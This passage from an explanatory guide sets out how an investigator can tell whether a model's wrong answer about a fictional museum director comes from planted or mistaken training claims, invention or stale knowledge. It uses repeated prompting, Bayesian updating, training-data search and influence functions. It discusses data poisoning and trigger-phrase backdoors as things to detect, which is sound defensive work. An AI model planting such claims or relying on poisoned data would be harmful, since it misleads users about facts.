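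Suppose that in December 2026 the model with a cutoff of June 2024 names Keller as director of the Northmoor Museum. The investigator knows from a current staff page that Osei has the job, but not why the model answered "Keller". The investigator first saves the exact prompt and repeats it with web search switched off. If the name disappears, it probably came from a fetched page. If it remains, the table shows what to expect from each cause. The "false claim" column covers both planted claims and honest mistakes, because the investigator can't use the model's answers to tell them apart.

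| Test | False claim in the training data (Keller) | Invention (Doyle) | Outdated fact (Brandt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again and reword | Usually the same name | Often several names | Usually the same name |
| Ask about particular dates | Wrong for every date | Wrong for every date | Right for dates before March 2025 |
| Check a dated list of directors | No match | No match | Match |
| Search the training data | Statement found | Statement not found | Statement found, mostly in old pages |
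| Ask a newer, independent model | Another name, unless it learned the same claim | Probably another name | Osei |

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine the results:

new probability of a cause ∝ old probability × chance of the result if that cause is right

In the example, the investigator initially assigns a probability of 60 percent to invention, 25 percent to a stale answer and 15 percent to a false claim in the training data. All the probabilities in the example are made up, and multiplying them assumes that the test results are independent for a given cause.

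### Ask again, in the same words and in others

The investigator asks the question ten times, each time in a new conversation. The software has to sample tokens at random, because if it always picks the most probable one, even a guess will be the same every time.

Suppose the model answers "Keller" all ten times, which would happen with 20 percent of invented answers and 90 percent of the others. The chance of invention falls to 25 percent, while the chances of a stale answer and a false claim rise to 47 and 28 percent. Invention is still possible because some invented answers are stable, as Simhi and colleagues found. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* suggests that this is because a model can build a false answer from real associations, using the same recall process that produces a correct one.

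Rewording the question tests whether the model has learned a better answer than the one it gave. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) separates errors made without the necessary information from errors made despite having it, and finds that even ordinary prompts can cause the second kind. This model can't have learned about Osei, but if another wording produces "Brandt", it had learned who was director at its cutoff. That makes missing knowledge a less likely explanation, and a competing claim or a misleading phrase in the prompt a more likely one. If "Keller" appears only with one particular phrase, that suggests a backdoor, although harmless wording can also cause wrong answers.

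Arguing with the model is less useful. Slocum and colleagues had a second model point out contradictions in a claim planted by fine-tuning, over four turns. The fine-tuned model usually kept to the claim unless it was blatantly absurd. In another model, up to about 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning made little difference. An answer the model keeps when challenged could therefore be either a planted falsehood or a fact.

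### Put a date in the question

Next, the investigator asks who directs the museum "as of December 2026", and who directed it in 2023. Including a date in the question often makes a model give a newer answer that it has learned but ranks second. Here the date can't produce "Osei", so the question about 2023 is more informative. A model whose only problem is stale knowledge should correctly answer "Brandt" to that question.

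Suppose the model answers "Keller" for both dates. This is weak evidence against a stale answer, but the investigator doesn't yet know whether Keller was ever director, so the example leaves the probabilities unchanged. A date can also mislead the investigator by prompting the model to make a new guess. If a newer model switched from "Brandt" to "Osei", staleness would be the likely cause, but a switch to a third name would show only that the date had affected the answer.

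### Match the answer to a dated record

The museum's annual reports list its directors and their dates. "Brandt" is on the list, so that answer would be strong evidence of stale knowledge. "Keller" is not on the list. If the list omits only 5 percent of genuine former directors, the chance that "Keller" is a stale answer drops to 4 percent. The chance that it came from a false claim is now 51 percent, and the chance that the model invented it is 45 percent.

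The list can omit a brief acting director, and a changed name can hide a match. A guess can also match an old answer by chance and be mistaken for stale knowledge. This is unlikely for a surname but quite likely for a question with only two or three possible answers. A name that became correct only after the model's cutoff can't be a memory of an old fact.

### Search the training data for the statement

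If the developer has published the training data, the investigator can look for the false statement directly. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that compares answers from the open OLMo models with all 4.6 trillion tokens of their training data. It relies on an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All copies of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the index, and the software can find them without reading the whole corpus. It works in three main steps:

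1. From each point in the answer, it finds the longest passage that also appears word for word in the training data, and drops passages that lie inside longer ones.
2. It multiplies together the overall frequencies of the tokens in each passage and keeps the passages with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain rare words. It keeps about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how well their words match the prompt and the answer.

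The search took about 4.5 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens. The results were not always relevant. A language model rated the relevance of the top document at an average of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

A surname alone is too short to trace, so the investigator should ask the model for a paragraph about the museum or search for documents that mention both it and Keller. Exact matching also misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, but on passages of more than 15 it ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did, because each new name interrupted the exact match.

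A match doesn't prove a cause either, as Liu and colleagues warn. For example, a page saying "Keller directs the Northmoor Museum choir" contains the false statement "Keller directs the Northmoor Museum", but is only about the choir.

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, searched training corpora for the false statements of several models. They asked whether each corpus contained the correct fact, an incorrect one or neither. The results depended on the subject:

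- When models recommended Python packages that were not in the public index, the names were often in the corpus. For OLMo, whose training data are public, the search found 28 of 73.
- When models gave US senators the wrong university, the corpus commonly contained the right one.
- When models described meetings between historical figures who could never have met, the two names rarely appeared in the same document.

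Some of the missing packages were real but deprecated, so answers counted as "hallucinations" can include stale ones. Others were names from private projects that made sense only within those projects.

Suppose the search finds several pages that call Keller the museum's director. If it would find such pages for 80 percent of learned answers, whether false or outdated, but only 2 percent of invented ones, the chance that the model learned a false claim rises to about 90 percent. The chance of a stale answer also rises slightly, to 8 percent, because Keller may be a real former director whom the list omits. If the search finds nothing, invention becomes the most likely explanation, at 80 percent.

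### Which documents influenced the answer?

Finding a statement in the training data doesn't show that it affected the model. Influence functions are meant to estimate the effect. For a training document z and an answer z′, the score is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the training penalty, and ∇L is its gradient, which describes how the penalty changes with each of the model's weights. H, the Hessian, describes how the average penalty curves around the trained weights. The score estimates, up to a constant factor, how much the penalty on the answer would rise if the developer retrained the model without the document. A high score for a page about Keller means that removing the page should make "Keller" less probable.

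The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the penalty, which is rarely true of language models. H is far too large to compute, so researchers approximate it. The score also covers only one document at a time. In the simplified case with 300 pages naming Keller and 100 naming Brandt, removing one false page lowers the probability of "Keller" only from 75 to 74.9 percent, while removing all 300 lowers it to zero.

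Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three approximations by retraining. They trained a small model on Wikipedia, then removed the sentences that linked the two names in each fact it had learned, such as Paris and France, along with many sentences that mentioned only one of the names. A second model, trained on the remaining text, did not learn 261 of these facts, roughly 40 percent, so the removed text had clearly mattered for those 261.

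Even so, at most 26 percent of the ten highest-scoring sentences for these facts mentioned both names. The best result on a second corpus was 35 percent. In the Wikipedia model, one method mostly picked sentences with only one of the names, including fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." An investigator using this method might get a list of pages that mention Keller in unrelated contexts.

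The models were small, but researchers have found similar problems in larger ones. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which documents supporting a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. In another study they cite, a keyword search found documents stating a fact more reliably than an influence method did. A text search is therefore a sensible first step for an investigator looking for a false statement. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) also cautions that using only one type of attribution method may give an incomplete picture.

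The direct test is to remove the suspected documents and retrain the model. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) checked its influence scores this way in a study of grammar, using about 5,700 GPU hours. Retraining a leading model would be too expensive in most cases.

### Compare with other models

If the model was fine-tuned from a public base model, the investigator can ask both models the same question. A false answer that only the fine-tuned model gives probably came from the later training. If both give it, it more likely came from pretraining. A base model may not respond to a question as an assistant would, so a better test is to compare the probabilities that the two models give to "Keller" and "Brandt".

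Asking an independently trained model the same question provides different evidence. Two models are unlikely to invent the same uncommon surname, so a second "Keller" would suggest that both learned it from their training data. It would not show that anyone planted the name, because developers use much of the same web text and both models could have learned the same honest mistake. A different name is weaker evidence, since the second model may not have trained on the false pages or may have learned from more accurate ones.

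The best way to test a suspected stale answer is to compare it with the answer from a model that has a later cutoff. If the older model's answer is "Brandt" and the newer one's is "Osei", the difference is consistent with the date of the appointment. But a newer model can still answer "Brandt" if old pages dominate its training data.

### What if the training data are closed?

Most developers of leading models don't publish their training data, but an outsider can still repeat the question, vary the date, check the record and compare models. They can also look for a source by searching a public corpus that the model may have trained on. Ravichander and colleagues searched OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, for the 25 non-existent packages that GPT-4 had named, and found 13. They acknowledge that using a stand-in for the training data makes the attribution less accurate. A match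 shows that the false statement was available before training but doesn't prove that the model read it, and the lack of a match is even weaker evidence.

Archived web pages can rule out some sources. A model whose training ended in June 2024 can't have learned "Keller" from a page first published in 2025. The investigator should use the date an archive saved the page, because a publisher can put any date on the page itself.

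The developer can do more, because OLMoTrace's core software is open source and works for any model if the operator has the full training data. An outsider could ask the developer to run the search and report the matching pages without releasing the corpus, but would have to trust that the search was complete.

### Cases with more than one cause

Lamba and colleagues point out that causes from different stages of a model's development can overlap. Even when a fact has changed, a wrong answer about it may not be stale. The small models that Elbadry and colleagues tested gave names that matched no record more often than they gave outdated ones, perhaps because they had never learned the old answers.

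A planted claim can also be one that used to be true. After Osei's appointment in March 2025, someone might publish hundreds of new pages saying that Brandt is still the director. If a model trained in 2026 then names Brandt, the answer is both stale and poisoned. Checking the list of directors would show only that the answer is stale. To find the poisoning, the investigator would have to notice how many of the pages naming Brandt date from after Brandt left. This affects the choice of remedy, because adding more recent web text could add more of the planted pages.

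Terminology can blur this distinction further. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) uses "poisoning" for outdated documents that override a model's correct answer when a search retrieves them, even when no adversary is involved.

Honest misinformation is even harder to tell from poisoning, because the two differ only in intent, which can't be detected in the model's weights. Evidence of intent has to come from outside the model, for example from messages between the people involved or a group of new sites under one owner. Many copies of the same sentence don't prove intent, since news sites routinely republish one another's articles. Without better evidence, the investigator can say that the model probably learned a false claim, but not that someone poisoned it.

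### When updating a model causes new errors

Fine-tuning a model on recent appointments to correct stale answers can make it less accurate about other facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 on different mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar facts. The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly, and its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to the number of them it had learned.

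In the most extreme case, where all the training facts were unfamiliar and the model had learned them all, it correctly answered only 55.8 percent of the test questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning. Stopping training early kept the figure at 95.6 percent, but by then the model had learned few of the new facts. Early stopping therefore does little to help a developer who wants the model to learn that Osei is the director.

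Later work has confirmed the problem and found better remedies. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites studies that found the problem in long answers and ordinary instruction data as well as short questions. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model 8,000 familiar facts and 8,000 unfamiliar ones. The model's accuracy on other facts it already knew fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. When they left out the unfamiliar facts, that accuracy stayed stable.

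They reduced the loss to about 2 points with self-distillation, which adds a second term to the training penalty:

L = L_task + λ · KL(earlier model ‖ updated model)

The added term grows as the updated model's token probabilities move away from those of a copy saved early in fine-tuning, and λ sets the term's weight. The model still learned almost as many of the new facts.

Kaplan and colleagues trace much of the damage to interference between similar names. Teaching a model that a fictional city called Bergadena is in Greece led to errors about real cities such as Milan. Facts about random identifiers caused almost no forgetting, even when there were a million of them. An update about museum directors might therefore do the most harm to what the model had learned about similar museums.

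The mix of new and familiar facts in training also matters. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic biographies to control which facts were new. When every training fact of one type, such as what each person had studied, was new, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Even a small amount of new material did serious harm if the training set had no familiar facts of the same type. Adding some familiar facts late in training reduced the damage. An update containing only new appointments would therefore be risky.

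These studies count errors on questions that the model could previously answer, but they don't establish whether each wrong answer was invented, outdated or copied from the new data. An investigator who suspects an update should ask the previous version the same question. If that version answers correctly every time and the updated one doesn't, the update is the likely cause, even if the update's training data never mentioned the museum.
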